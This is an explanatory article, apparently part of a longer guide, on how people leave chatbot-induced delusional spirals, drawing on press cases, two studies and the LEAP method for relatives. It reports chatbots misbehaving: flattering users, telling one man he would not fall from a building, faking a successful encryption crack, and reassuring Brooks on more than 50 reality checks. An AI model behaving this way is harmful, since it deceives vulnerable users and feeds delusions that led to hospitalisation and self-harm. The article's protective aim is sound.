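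### Asking the chatbot for the truth

Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, began to doubt this while questioning ChatGPT. He had used it for spreadsheets and legal advice until May 2025, when he asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation. Some weeks later he asked whether he could jump off the 19-storey building he was in and fly if he completely believed he could. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, ChatGPT assured him he would not fall. He became suspicious at this point, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

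He told the chatbot to stop "gassing me up" and tell him the truth. According to Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'*, the chatbot replied that it had already broken 12 other people and that he was the first to survive and demand reform. This apparent confession also flattered him by giving him a new and even more important role. Jared Moore, who led the Stanford study of chat logs, said the chatbot was "still being sycophantic".

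Torres's doubt does not seem to have freed him. In June 2025, eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reported that he now believed he was responsible for protecting ChatGPT's "morality". *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, however, says his delusion lifted. Both could be right if he stopped believing in the simulation but still trusted the chatbot that had told him about it. eWeek and Raw Story both retell a single New York Times investigation, and neither reports what happened to him afterward.

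Other users also asked their chatbots directly, without success. Nicholls and Small asked many times. Michael Lines, who is suing OpenAI, told ChatGPT he was worried he was delusional. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports his allegation that the chatbot persisted and that the exchanges led him to attempt suicide. These failures are consistent with Mehta and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

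### Friends, relatives and hospital care

Tan started talking about philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. He had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions and admits he should have been better prepared than most. He and the chatbot spent one or two hours a day on a moral theory meant to make advanced AI safe. He came to suspect that the world was a simulation, and by the end he believed that everything was conscious, including the scraps of packaging in his room. His friends knew about the project and supported it, but he had held back the details until he could perfect them, so their support provided very little outside perspective.

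In December he sent paranoid messages to several friends and a group chat, which prompted people to call him. His roommate and another friend persuaded him to go to hospital, but they didn't change his beliefs, and he got worse on the ward. He thought that Chinese agents were controlling his parents and that a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill another patient. Staff or relatives later told him that he had not slept for two weeks. Then something changed, he began to sleep, and he went home within a week.

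Tan does not know whether medication, exhaustion or a kind of acceptance ended his delusions. He also lists other likely contributors to the breakdown, including an earlier, milder episode, approaching exams, several nights without sleep and a cannabis edible. His essay mentions no conversations with ChatGPT on the ward. If there were none, his delusions kept growing for two weeks without it, which suggests that by then the illness no longer depended on the chatbot. He left the ward with nightmares and occasional flashbacks but finished his exams, and he later founded a project to warn others.

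Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who started using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to find ways of making money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time. By spring 2025 he believed it was alive. He stopped sleeping and thought he was having a fatal brain haemorrhage.

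Jim's family saw that he was ill but didn't know why. His partner thought he seemed drunk, although he had been sober for more than ten years. The family called paramedics and took him to doctors and several emergency departments, all of which sent him home. Meanwhile, the family encouraged him to use his laptop, because nothing else kept him still. Jim suspected the chatbot, but whenever he tried to explain this, his family and doctors seemed to hear something completely different.

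In April 2025 Jim damaged a neighbour's property, called the police and begged them to jail him, hoping to force a medical assessment. He entered a psychiatric facility under the Mental Health Act that day. The doctors did not connect his condition to the chatbot either and gave him access to his devices, so he kept messaging Grok from the ward. A few months later, after he had recovered, he read an article about Brisson and then spoke to him by phone. Jim had been wondering whether the episode was a one-off caused by his troubled past, and the call gave him another explanation. Unlike James, whose belief ended because of a similar story, Jim had already recovered and needed the story to understand what had happened to him.

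Hospital care does not always end a loop. Lines logged back in to ChatGPT within days of waking up in hospital, and he alleges that the chatbot tried to coax him back.

None of the six people came out simply because a friend or relative told them that they were wrong. In another case, Alexander Taylor, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, believed that OpenAI had killed a chatbot persona he loved. According to Raw Story, when his father told him that AI was an echo chamber, Taylor punched him and grabbed a knife. Police later shot Taylor dead. These accounts are a poor basis for concluding that talking never helps, because journalists are unlikely to write about people whose friends or relatives talked them out of a belief before it led to a crisis.

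### How the exits combined

A single turning point makes a better story than a gradual change, and most of the six accounts have one. Several also describe other signals that came earlier or later:

| Person | Someone else's matching story | Failed prediction or own test | Action by other people | Hospital care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | Ended the belief | None reported | None reported | None reported |
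| Nicholls | Ended the belief | Product failed, chatbot reassured him | None reported | None reported |
| Small | Came later | First failure explained away, second ended the belief | None reported | None reported |
| Tan | None reported | None reported | Persuaded him to go to hospital | Delusions ended during the stay |
| Jim | Came later | None reported | Family sought help, doctors sent him home | Recovered after admission |
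| Torres | None reported | Raised doubt, which the chatbot redirected | None reported | None reported |

James's is the only account in which a single signal was enough to end the belief. Nicholls and Small each had an earlier failure that shook the belief without ending it, and Tan needed friends to get him to the treatment. With so few cases, this is only a pattern to look for, but it suggests that an objection that seems to achieve nothing may still make the next one more effective. Torres is the only one of the six whose account has no clear ending, and the only one not reported to have had help or evidence from outside the chat.

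### What the King's College London survey counted

In a larger collection of accounts, people rarely reported having recovered. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted through the Human Line Project's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the other 90. Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked whether it mentioned particular symptoms, harms and outcomes, and a third settled disagreements.

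The raters found delusions clearly present in 102 reports. Of all 185 reports, they coded recovery in eight (4.3%) and continuing symptoms in 30. The 4.3% cannot be read as a recovery rate, because at least 147 reports fell into neither group. The form for relatives and friends asked about the type of harm, changes in behaviour and isolation, but not about recovery, so a mother whose son got better could easily have filled it in without saying so. Morrin and colleagues caution that a report not mentioning an outcome is no evidence that the outcome did not occur.

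The raters also had trouble agreeing on what counted as recovery. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For recovery, the raters agreed on 77.8% of reports. They would have agreed on about 66% by chance, so kappa was only 0.35, among the lowest values in the study. They initially disagreed about roughly 41 reports, five times the number finally coded as recoveries.

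Reported outcomes also depend heavily on who wrote the report. Affected users reported all eight recoveries and six cases of continuing symptoms, while relatives and others reported no recoveries and 24 cases of continuing symptoms. If no report falls into both groups, 8 of the 14 people with a known outcome in the first-hand reports had recovered, compared with none of the 24 in the second-hand reports. Neither figure is a recovery rate, because a user usually has to have partly recovered before reporting that a chatbot harmed him, while a relative is more likely to write when things are still going badly. The raters coded loss of insight in 60% of the second-hand reports and 22.1% of the first-hand ones, which fits this explanation, although Morrin and colleagues note that relatives may also be describing more severe cases.

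The survey's published variables do not include what ended each episode, so they cannot be used to rank the causes. Of the 185 people, 55 had seen a health professional and 39 had been in hospital. Many of the others, if their episodes ended, may have come out of them through everyday life rather than professional care.

### What the Stanford interviews add

Interviewers can ask about things that a web form leaves out. *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with people from an online community for those who had been through a spiral. The interviews began in November 2025 and had reached 15 participants by April 2026, but the short paper and poster cover only the first nine.

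A recurring theme, which Yang and colleagues list under insulation from reality, was that participants had rejected the concerns of people around them, including family members. This gives some support to the impression from the six individual accounts that a relative's worry rarely ends a loop directly. Yang and colleagues do not say in the poster how many of the nine had rejected such concerns, how the relatives raised them or whether any of the warnings had a delayed effect.

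Participants also described what they called "the break". One concluded, "I was just wrong", and another took up activities that had nothing to do with technology. Some people kept using chatbots after giving up the belief. One participant was too productive with them to stop, and another had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Small also still uses chatbots, and switches hers into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels herself being drawn in. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang et al., 2026) also reports that some participants had formed romantic or other close attachments without setting out to.

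Attachment of this kind can outlast the belief. Moore and colleagues quote a participant in the Stanford chat logs who told the chatbot that it was just an AI but excused its lies because "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". When the problem is dependence, there may be no single moment of discovery. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), a study of what users write about their own chatbot use, found that people who struggled to control their use described recovery as rebuilding routines, seeing other people and deliberately using the chatbot less. These users often resisted being treated as irrational, even while describing their distress.

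### Whose accounts are missing

These accounts rely on memory, which is an obvious weakness. Tan had to learn from others how long he had gone without sleep, and people reconstruct events like these partly from what they have read since. Even well-documented cases are reported differently. Bond reports that Small was doing her regular writing when ChatGPT told her it had been with her through lifetimes. In the CBS News version, the spiral began after she asked how long they had been working together. The versions are compatible, but they give different impressions of who started it. Nicholls's failed tests appear in the CBS News report but not in Harrison Dupré's, so someone who read only Harrison Dupré's would think that the television report alone had ended Nicholls's spiral.

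The accounts also come largely from one community. James, Nicholls and Small became moderators of the Human Line group, and Jim was in touch with its founder. The King's College reports came through the same organisation's website, Brisson co-wrote the paper, and the Stanford team recruited from a similar online community. Some people may appear in more than one of these sources, which would make the agreement between them weaker evidence than it looks.

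This kind of recruitment probably exaggerates the importance of news stories. James learned where to find the group from the same article that changed his mind, and the group put reporters and researchers in touch with members who wanted to talk. A man who lost interest in his theory during a week of camping would have had no reason to join. News stories may also have worked best in 2025, when few people had heard of such cases. Someone who already knows about Brooks and has decided that his own case is different, as Tan did with Setzer, will not be as shocked by another article.

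These accounts seldom include people who are still in a loop, except through relatives, and they cannot include some of those who were harmed most. Four of the second-hand reports to the King's College team described a death by suicide. People who remain convinced have no reason to fill in a form about harm, and they might say they saw through the same newspaper article, hospital stay or failed prediction that others say ended their loop. Brooks told Harrison Dupré that some people his group encounters no longer even need ChatGPT, because they now "see their delusion in everything".

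## How friends and relatives can notice a loop and raise doubt

404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes how Michael asked on social media for a second opinion on a programming project, and his friend David offered to take a look (both names were changed). The code made no sense, and any of it that ran did nothing. When David asked for more context, Michael said he had been using ChatGPT a lot and sent thousands of pages of conversations, which mixed broken code with musings on spirituality, base particles and tetrahedral structures. Michael thought he and ChatGPT had found a critical flaw in humanity's understanding of physics.

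David and Michael had been discussing religion and theories about the world for years, so an odd idea alone would probably not have worried David. He worried because Michael spoke as if this one were obvious. David felt he was talking to a member of a cult. He had no name for what was happening, but he had already checked a piece of the work himself and got Michael talking about how anyone could know that ChatGPT wasn't lying. Then the conversation moved from the code to quantum entanglement, and David lost his best argument, because a mistake in a new theory of physics is harder to show to a friend than a program that does nothing.

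### Signs visible from outside

Friends and relatives rarely see the conversation, so they have to judge by changes in the user's life. The examples below come from press interviews. In one, Harrison Dupré reports that the wife of a man who uses the pseudonym Dex came to believe she was communicating with spiritual entities inside ChatGPT.

| Sign | In a reported case | In heavy but harmless use |
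|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Nicholls slept less and less as his project with ChatGPT took over | A late night before a deadline, then a normal one |
| Secrecy | James passed his project off at home as a kind of Alexa | The person seldom mentions the chatbot but talks about it freely if asked |
| A mission | ChatGPT told Nicholls that he was uniquely qualified and had a duty to protect others | An ambitious project that can wait until after a holiday |
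| New vocabulary | Dex's wife spoke and wrote in what seemed to him a foreign language | The jargon of a new hobby, which the person can explain |
| Withdrawal | Dex found himself "kicked to the curb" without knowing why | Fewer evenings out during a busy month |

The third column is common sense. These interviews and the Stanford chat logs both lack a comparison group, so nobody can say how often each sign would raise a false alarm.

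Changes in a person's usual behaviour are a better sign of a loop than hours of use, particularly when several changes appear within a few weeks. A programmer may spend ten hours a day with a chatbot, complain about its mistakes and still sleep normally. Her complaints are reassuring because they mean that she still checks the output against something else. Friends and relatives can also notice how the person reacts when something interrupts the project. Annoyance at missing an evening of it is normal for an enthusiast, but someone who says that the world cannot wait for the project may be in a loop.

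Friends and relatives can listen for new vocabulary, which often shows what role the person now has in the story. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, sort published cases into four themes: a messianic mission, an AI that has come to life, a love affair and a conspiracy. They drew these themes from a small number of cases, mostly reported in the press, and offer them as hypotheses. One user received the title "spark bearer" for bringing a persona called Lumina to life. A relative who hears a new title like this, or a personal name for the chatbot, has a good reason to ask about it.

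Secrecy and withdrawal also matter because isolation removes "alternative, more normalizing explanations", as Tong and colleagues put it in describing earlier research on psychosis. A colleague, for example, might suggest that a strange noise on the phone line is just a bad connection. University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* warns that people who discuss paranoid ideas only with a chatbot could get into deeper trouble than they would have without AI. But withdrawal may also have come before the chatbot use. Tong and colleagues cite a study of 3,270 German adults in which people who often used chatbots for personal conversations were lonelier and more isolated, though such a link cannot show which caused which.

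### When to get emergency help

Some signs leave no time for a careful conversation. The order here follows ordinary practice in mental health emergencies and the cases already described. It is not a validated scale for chatbot users. Someone should call an emergency number (911 in the United States and Canada, 999 in Britain, 112 in the European Union) or take the person to an emergency department if he or she:

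- talks about suicide, says goodbye, or believes that dying would lead somewhere better or that nothing can cause injury;
- threatens someone, or feels a duty to act against a supposed enemy;
- has barely slept for several days, or has stopped eating or drinking;
- has stopped taking psychiatric medication and is becoming agitated, confused or suspicious;
- can no longer look after himself or herself, or a child who depends on them.

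If it is safe, somebody should stay with the person until help arrives. In the United States and Canada, anyone, including relatives, can also call or text 988, the suicide and crisis line. A person who has stopped medication but seems well should still speak to the prescriber that day, because stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous.

Someone with a firm delusion but none of these dangers needs a medical appointment within days, even if they have never been ill before. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, so many families will have no earlier illness to compare this one with. An appointment within days is also needed when someone is about to give up a job or spend savings on the project. If someone is secretive and spends long hours with the chatbot but has no fixed false belief, there is time for several conversations.

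A friend or relative who goes to the appointment should tell the doctor about the chatbot. None of the doctors who saw Jim, the British sign-maker, connected his state to Grok. A short written note works better than explaining aloud in the waiting room. It can list how much the person has slept, which medicines and drugs they have taken, what they now believe and how long they spend with the chatbot each day.

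Drugs make a crisis harder to interpret. Harrison Dupré describes a retired woman who flew to her son after learning that he was using methamphetamine and had become absorbed in ChatGPT, which fed his paranoia and anger. Some nights he screamed and threw things in the basement and would not let her near him, but he wanted to know that she was there. She sat at the top of the stairs, talked to him and texted suicide hotlines. Keeping her distance but staying within earshot was sensible, though if there had been threats or weapons, she would have needed to leave and call for help.

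Police can make matters worse, as the death of Alexander Taylor showed. A caller should immediately say that this is a mental health emergency and whether there are weapons in the house, and ask for officers or a crisis team with mental health training.

### Why flat contradiction tends to fail

The most widely taught way of talking to people who do not believe they are ill grew out of arguments between Xavier Amador, an American psychologist, and his older brother Henry, who had schizophrenia. Whenever Amador found that Henry had stopped his medication, he reminded him of what the doctor had said, and Henry would deny that the doctor had said it. Amador (2015) recalls that both of them grew angrier as they argued, until Henry told him, "You're the one who needs help, not me!" and usually walked away.

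When others raise doubts, a person in a chatbot loop can turn to a companion that will take his side within seconds. National Geographic's *What is AI-induced psychosis?* describes Kendra, a TikTok user whose AI companion, Henry, agreed with her that her psychiatrist had secret feelings for her. Her followers' concern was reasonable, but it first led her to talk to the chatbot more, livestreaming the conversations to prove them wrong. Viewers then filled the stream with warnings and diagnoses.

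Shame also makes it harder to back down. Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project told Harrison Dupré that the situation is like an abusive relationship, because people do not want to admit that someone has manipulated them. A husband who shouts that the whole thing is nonsense is asking his wife to admit, in front of the person she has just been arguing with, that she is wrong and has been a fool. The belief may also help her in some way. In CU Anschutz's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, a clinician makes this point about psychosis and says that telling someone to "just snap out of it" pushes them further away.

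All of this is based on experience and clinical opinion. No experiment has compared contradiction with listening in people in a delusional spiral with a chatbot. Changing the subject also has drawbacks. *Intent to Understand the Meaning of Psychotic Symptoms During Patient-Psychiatrist Interactions* explains that many psychiatrists learned to avoid discussing delusions for fear of reinforcing them. In one study of consultations with psychotic patients, 19% of psychiatrists showed "flight" reactions, such as looking down or freezing. Patients who cannot discuss what worries them most may stop coming. Likewise, people whose relatives avoid the subject may discuss it elsewhere.

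### How LEAP works

Amador's alternative is LEAP, which stands for listen, empathise, agree and partner. He developed it with Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy. In *When Patients Don’t Know They Are Ill*, Amador (2026) explains the steps for clinicians but says families can use them too.

The relative listens to find out what the person wants, feels and believes, then says it back and asks whether that was right. Improving MI Practices, which restates the method for families, says the aim is to learn and not just to listen. The feeling matters more than the details of the person's theory. Tong and colleagues reproduce a scheme from earlier research that links anxiety with delusions of persecution and elevated mood with delusions of grandeur, which gives a relative some idea of which feelings to listen for.

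To empathise, the relative responds to the feeling, which is real even if its supposed cause is not. Amador gives the example of telling a man who fears the CIA that anyone in his position would be scared and angry. In a demonstration of the method in Boston University's *LEAP for Pills in the Trash Transcription* (2023), a young woman discovers that a man has thrown away his medication. He is visibly surprised when she repeats what she has heard and says she would feel the same in his place, without saying she is worried or reminding him of the doctors' advice.

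**Agree.** They look for something they both want, such as a night's sleep or fewer arguments at home. Amador writes these points down and lets the other person edit them. People who deny being ill often admit that they are exhausted, cannot concentrate or feel alone because nobody believes them.

In the **Partner** step, the relative asks permission to make a suggestion and ties it to something the two have already agreed on. Amador advises checking the mood first, since an offer made while either side is angry will probably fail. He talks about being "effective" or "resilient" rather than promising that treatment will make someone calm, because a person who feels under threat does not feel safe being calm.

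Eventually the person will ask, "Do you believe me?" Amador recommends getting the person's permission to delay the answer, promising to come back to it, and asking another question first. If the person insists, the relative answers honestly, but she also apologises that her answer may disappoint, acknowledges that she could be wrong, and proposes that they agree to disagree.

A relative who has just learned to reflect what a user says and empathise with him may sound much like the chatbots in the Stanford logs. But she describes the belief as his ("you feel that they are watching you") and doesn't offer evidence for it, praise him or give his discovery a name. She also gives her opinion when he asks for it. She can say "I'd be frightened too if I thought that", which shows empathy without supporting the belief. Saying "You may be onto something", even just to keep the peace, does support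 it, and he can quote it to the chatbot.

Some people will find the tactical side of LEAP more troubling than Amador does. He tells clinicians to connect a patient's goals with the symptoms they want to treat, but not to explain the connection. This could go badly wrong in a family. A man who already suspects a plot might find the book and conclude that his wife has been manipulating him. Amador's reply to a similar worry is that honest disagreement, offered with empathy, strengthens trust. That answer works only if the relative eventually voices her disagreement, so she should not put it off indefinitely.

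The method takes practice. *Já nemám problém, to vy jste blázni!* (2021), a Czech review for clinicians, warns that people are tempted to return to their old habits of conversation when they first try it. Some courses teach it to relatives, and CMHA Edmonton's *LEAP Training* (2025) advertises one in Canada that is free for family members.

### A sample conversation

This invented conversation returns to the man who believes gravity is a kind of vibration and has been drafting a letter to a space agency. His sister brings lunch on a Saturday and waits until he has eaten, because neither of them argues well when hungry.

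She says he looks tired and asks how he has been sleeping. He tells her he gets about three hours a night because there is so much to finish before the letter goes out. They may be able to agree about sleep later, but for now she leaves it and asks him to explain the theory. If she started with the remedy, he would know she had made up her mind before she arrived.

He talks for ten minutes and she doesn't correct him. Then she says, "So you think gravity is a vibration, and you feel you have to tell the agency before someone else gets there. Have I got that right?" The words "you think" and "you feel" attribute the belief to him. Her question also lets him correct her, so he explains the idea himself instead of relying on the chatbot's wording.

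He says yes and adds that people at work have stopped listening. "If I thought I'd found something that big and nobody would listen," she says, "I'd be lonely. I probably wouldn't sleep either." Because she says "if", she isn't endorsing his claim. She focuses on loneliness because it may be part of what keeps him talking to the chatbot, and because she can do something about it.

"So do you believe me?" he asks. His sister promises to answer, but asks if he would first tell her what would happen if the letter went out with a mistake in it. He thinks about it and says he would look like a crank. She has delayed her opinion, as Amador suggests, and her brother has raised the possibility of an error himself, which is more useful than hearing it from her.

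He asks again, so she tells him. "I'm sorry, I know you'd like me to say yes, but I don't see it the way you do. I'm not a physicist and I could be wrong, and I'd rather not fight about it." She doesn't list her reasons, because he could paste them all into the chat and quickly get a rebuttal to each one.

"But we both want that letter to be right before anyone reads it," she goes on, "and we both want you to get some sleep." He agrees. She writes the two points on an envelope and he changes "right" to "watertight", which makes the list his as well as hers.

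Then she asks whether she can help him check the theory. She suggests that he pick one prediction they could measure at home and write down what they would see if the theory were wrong. She also asks him to put off both the letter and the chatbot until Tuesday. He likes the test. He won't stop using the chatbot entirely, but he agrees to leave it alone after ten at night and to hold the letter until Tuesday. She accepts, because he is more likely to keep a promise he shaped himself, and because he will need a reason to let her come back. If he had told her that he hadn't slept for four days and that the agency was sending men to his door, she would have dropped this and got him to a doctor.

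### What the trials of LEAP measured

The sister's approach has much less evidence behind it than its teachers' confidence suggests. Amador cites one randomised trial of LEAP with patients, by Paillot, Goetz and Amador (2009), a single page in a supplement to *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, but doesn't give its results. The title, as given in *Já nemám problém, to vy jste blázni!*, describes a double-blind study of a psychotherapy meant to improve motivation for change, insight into schizophrenia and adherence to medication. "Double-blind" needs qualification, since a therapist always knows which therapy he is delivering. Amador also co-wrote the paper and directs the institute that teaches the method.

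A doctoral study that Amador also cites randomly assigned 48 mental health workers to a LEAP group or a control group and asked them how they talked to patients. Those trained in LEAP reported that they listened reflectively, delayed giving their opinions and partnered on shared goals more than the control group did. The two groups did not differ significantly on client-centred listening or empathising. The workers rated themselves, and the study did not measure whether patients benefited.

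In 1998 Amador and Beck designed a six-session programme to improve insight and adherence to medication among hospital patients with schizophrenia. Amador writes that it did not appear to improve insight, but it did improve the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist. LEAP developed from the part that worked, so it is a method for getting someone to accept help from a person he trusts, even while he keeps the belief. For the brother, success would mean that he sleeps, delays the letter and agrees to see a doctor, though he might still think that gravity is a vibration.

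Other research supports parts of the approach:

- Day and colleagues studied 228 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and found that good relationships with staff during an acute admission went with better attitudes to treatment and better adherence. Patients who were less ill may also have been easier to get on with.
- *Interventions to Improve Medication Adherence in Schizophrenia*, a review of research from 1980 to 2000, is Amador's main support for preferring motivational techniques to teaching people about their illness. It accepted studies that had compared groups without assigning patients at random.
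- Later results for motivational interviewing, a questioning style that draws out a person's own reasons for change and one of the roots of LEAP, were mixed. Barkhof, Meijer and colleagues said so when they introduced their own randomised trial with 114 patients.
- *Awareness of Illness and Nonadherence to Antipsychotic Medications Among Persons With Schizophrenia* describes a cognitive therapy that improved adherence in a mixed group of psychotic patients. A repeat of the study with schizophrenia patients alone found no significant improvement.

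There is also evidence that careful discussion of psychotic experiences can help. *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Schizophrenia* summarises a trial by Kuipers and colleagues in which outpatients with distressing psychotic symptoms had either 20 sessions of cognitive behaviour therapy over nine months or their usual treatment. Half of the therapy group improved, compared with 31% of the others, or roughly one extra patient for every five treated. But the early trials of this kind were small and often lacked independent assessors who did not know which treatment a patient had received. The therapists were also expert clinical psychologists, so a relative who lists objections to a belief should not expect the same result.

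All of these studies predate modern chatbots and concern diagnosed psychotic illness, mostly schizophrenia. Their findings may not apply as well to chatbot users, partly because LEAP assumes that the person has anosognosia, a neurological inability to recognise one's own illness. Amador estimates that about half of people with schizophrenia have it, and he says it probably won't go away once it has lasted more than six months. Tong and colleagues suggest that loss of insight in chatbot cases comes instead from the user's need for confirmation and the chatbot's tendency to supply it, though they have not tested this. Amador also acknowledges that unawareness can be temporary in mania and acute psychosis.

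If they are right about even some users, LEAP may place too little emphasis on offering evidence. Michael had asked for a second opinion, so refusing to give one would have been strange, and David's question about whether ChatGPT might be lying was fair. It seems reasonable to listen first in every case, and to offer evidence sooner when the person asks for it or has begun to doubt.

### Testing a claim, pausing and bringing someone in

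A friend or relative can use a test to raise doubt that an opinion would not, as long as both people agree beforehand on what would count as failure. The odds calculations from the simulated conversations show why.

Suppose the brother is again 99.2% confident, with odds of about 130 to 1, and predicts that a coil will get lighter on the kitchen scales when he switches it on. He accepts that the chance of seeing no change is only 10% if his theory is true, but 95% if it is false. When the coil doesn't get lighter, his odds fall by a factor of 9.5 (95 ÷ 10), to about 14 to 1, and his confidence falls to 93%. Two more independent failures of the same kind would bring his confidence down to 13%.

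Suppose he asks the chatbot about the first failure, and it suggests that the coil needs tuning. He comes to think that there was an 80% chance of seeing no change even if the theory is true. The factor drops to about 1.2, and he remains 99% confident. These figures are invented, and people do not calculate like this in everyday life, but ChatGPT's reassurances had much the same effect on Chad Nicholls after his failed tests. The sister should get the prediction in writing and look at the result with her brother before he tells the chatbot about it. She should also stay with him afterwards, because losing his life's work may leave him very distressed.

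No one should test a claim if being wrong could hurt somebody. A user's belief that he cannot be injured, or that he no longer needs his medication, is a reason to call for help.

Scientific claims suit this approach because they usually include predictions about what will happen, to what, and when, such as whether a piece of code will run. A user's belief that spiritual beings speak through the chatbot may predict nothing in particular. She can interpret their silence as a test and their speech as proof that they are real, so every outcome is about as likely whether or not the belief is true, and the factor stays near 1. Allan Brooks also told Harrison Dupré that religion already belongs to the realm of personal belief, and a relative has no obvious standing to tell someone that her religion is wrong. It is usually better to leave the metaphysics alone and ask whether she thinks the entity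 wants her to give up sleep, money or her friends. She may be willing to discuss that. Some spiritual beliefs also include predictions that can be checked, such as Micky Small's appointments with her soulmate.

Asking someone to take a break from the chatbot works best when the break has a fixed end and a purpose the person shares. "Leave it until Tuesday so that you can read the letter with fresh eyes" is easier to accept than "you're addicted to that thing". It also helps to plan something for that time, preferably with other people, since a lonely person with an empty weekend is likely to return to the chatbot soon. If relatives take the phone away, someone who believes his family is working against him will see it as proof.

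The person should help choose any outside expert, since he has to trust the verdict. A physicist should receive the claim and the calculation, without the chatbot's praise or the sister's opinion, and should point to one specific error if there is one. "This is crackpot stuff" may be accurate, but it gives the person nothing to check. An expert may not reply to a stranger's letter, and a former teacher or colleague is often easier to reach.

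Someone who has been through a similar spiral can show the person that a chatbot said the same things to him. Brooks's support group is one place to find such a person, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the group's supporters use LEAP themselves. An introduction may help more after a failed test, when the person already has doubts. It is also better to offer the introduction ("Would you like to talk to a man who had this happen?") than to have a stranger call unannounced.

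### Dex and his wife

None of this works reliably, even for someone with strong reasons to keep trying. Dex had been with his wife for more than a decade and had two young children with her when she began to behave erratically. She had already withdrawn from him when he found out about the entities in ChatGPT. He turned to Reddit for an explanation and became one of the first four members of what is now the support group. Harrison Dupré reports that the spiral has affected nearly every part of his wife's personal and professional life, and that the couple are divorcing.

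Several things made it hard for him to approach her. The belief was spiritual, so he couldn't test it by running a program or checking a letter, and by the time he understood what was going on, she no longer confided in him. He may also have been part of the story that she and the chatbot were telling, although the article doesn't say so. The article also doesn't report what he said to her or give her side of the marriage, so it can't show that LEAP, or anything else, would have failed.

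Dex did come to understand better what he was dealing with. People who had come out of their own spirals told him how purposeful and important they had felt, how good it had been, and how cut off they were from everyone else. He found this hard to hear but useful. A relative who sees the loop only as a mistake will keep offering corrections, while the person in it may be weighing them against the most exciting months of her life.

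Relatives in this position often grieve for someone who is still alive. *Family psychoeducation to support patients with psychotic illness* cites a sample of people caring for a relative with severe mental illness, 39.7% of whom met the criteria for a complex grief reaction. Relatives may therefore need support whether or not the person gives up the belief. Dex is still looking for something that will get through to his wife, and he now helps other people out of their spirals, which he calls "wish fulfillment".

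## Asking a second AI system for its opinion

Allan Brooks, whose story helped James and Chad Nicholls out of their own loops, escaped his after another chatbot gave him an outside view. He gave his entire ChatGPT history to the New York Times, and the full investigation appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. The reporters had more than 3,000 pages of transcript, so their account relies less on memory than most accounts of recovery do.

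### Twenty-one days with Lawrence

Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter with no history of mental illness. On 6 May 2025, his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about the digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The conversation drifted into physics. When he remarked that current models of the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for the newspaper, considers this the point when the replies became flattering.

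By midnight Brooks, who had not finished high school, was asking whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. Over 21 days he spent an average of 14 hours a day in the conversation. He skipped meals, slept less and smoked more cannabis than usual. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

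On the fifth day, Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence. Lawrence developed his remarks into "Chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers emerge over time, and claimed to have used it to crack industry-standard encryption. It had first written real programs for this, but when they made little progress it faked a success, which Brooks lacked the training to detect. His best friend, Louis, was no more sceptical. He wrote, "You might be onto something!" and was soon caught up in the story himself.

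If Lawrence could break encryption, the world's computers were in danger, so Brooks set out to warn people. Lawrence drafted the warnings, and Brooks sent them to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. Lawrence told Brooks that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

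But the silence continued, and KIOS reports that it began to make Brooks doubt the work. He asked Lawrence whether it could all be a hallucination, and Lawrence insisted that the work was sound. Brooks then opened Gemini, the Google chatbot he used for his job, and described what he and Lawrence had built and what it could do. Gemini put the chances of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that language models can produce convincing but false narratives. Brooks went back and confronted ChatGPT, which admitted after a long exchange that none of it was real.

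### How much credit Gemini deserves

In one conversation, Gemini gave Brooks the reality check that ChatGPT had failed to give him more than 50 times. It also helped that Brooks consulted Gemini late, when he had waited in vain for an answer from the authorities and was looking for someone qualified to tell him whether his findings were real.

The odds calculations used earlier for a sister's opinion show how much this could matter. If Brooks expected Gemini to be right about such a question nine times out of ten, its verdict would have divided his odds by 9. If he had been 99.2% confident, he would have dropped only to about 93%. If the silence had already brought him down to 70%, the same verdict would have left him at about 21%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that asking Gemini in the first week might have done little.

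The second AI system's explanation probably helped Brooks as much as its verdict, because it gave him a reason to discount everything Lawrence had told him. Nicholls and James got much the same reason from news reports.

ChatGPT's confession deserves less credit. A chatbot that agrees with a user's beliefs is also likely to agree eventually if the user keeps expressing doubts, so the confession was hardly more independent than its earlier praise. It may still have mattered to Brooks, who had trusted the chatbot for weeks.

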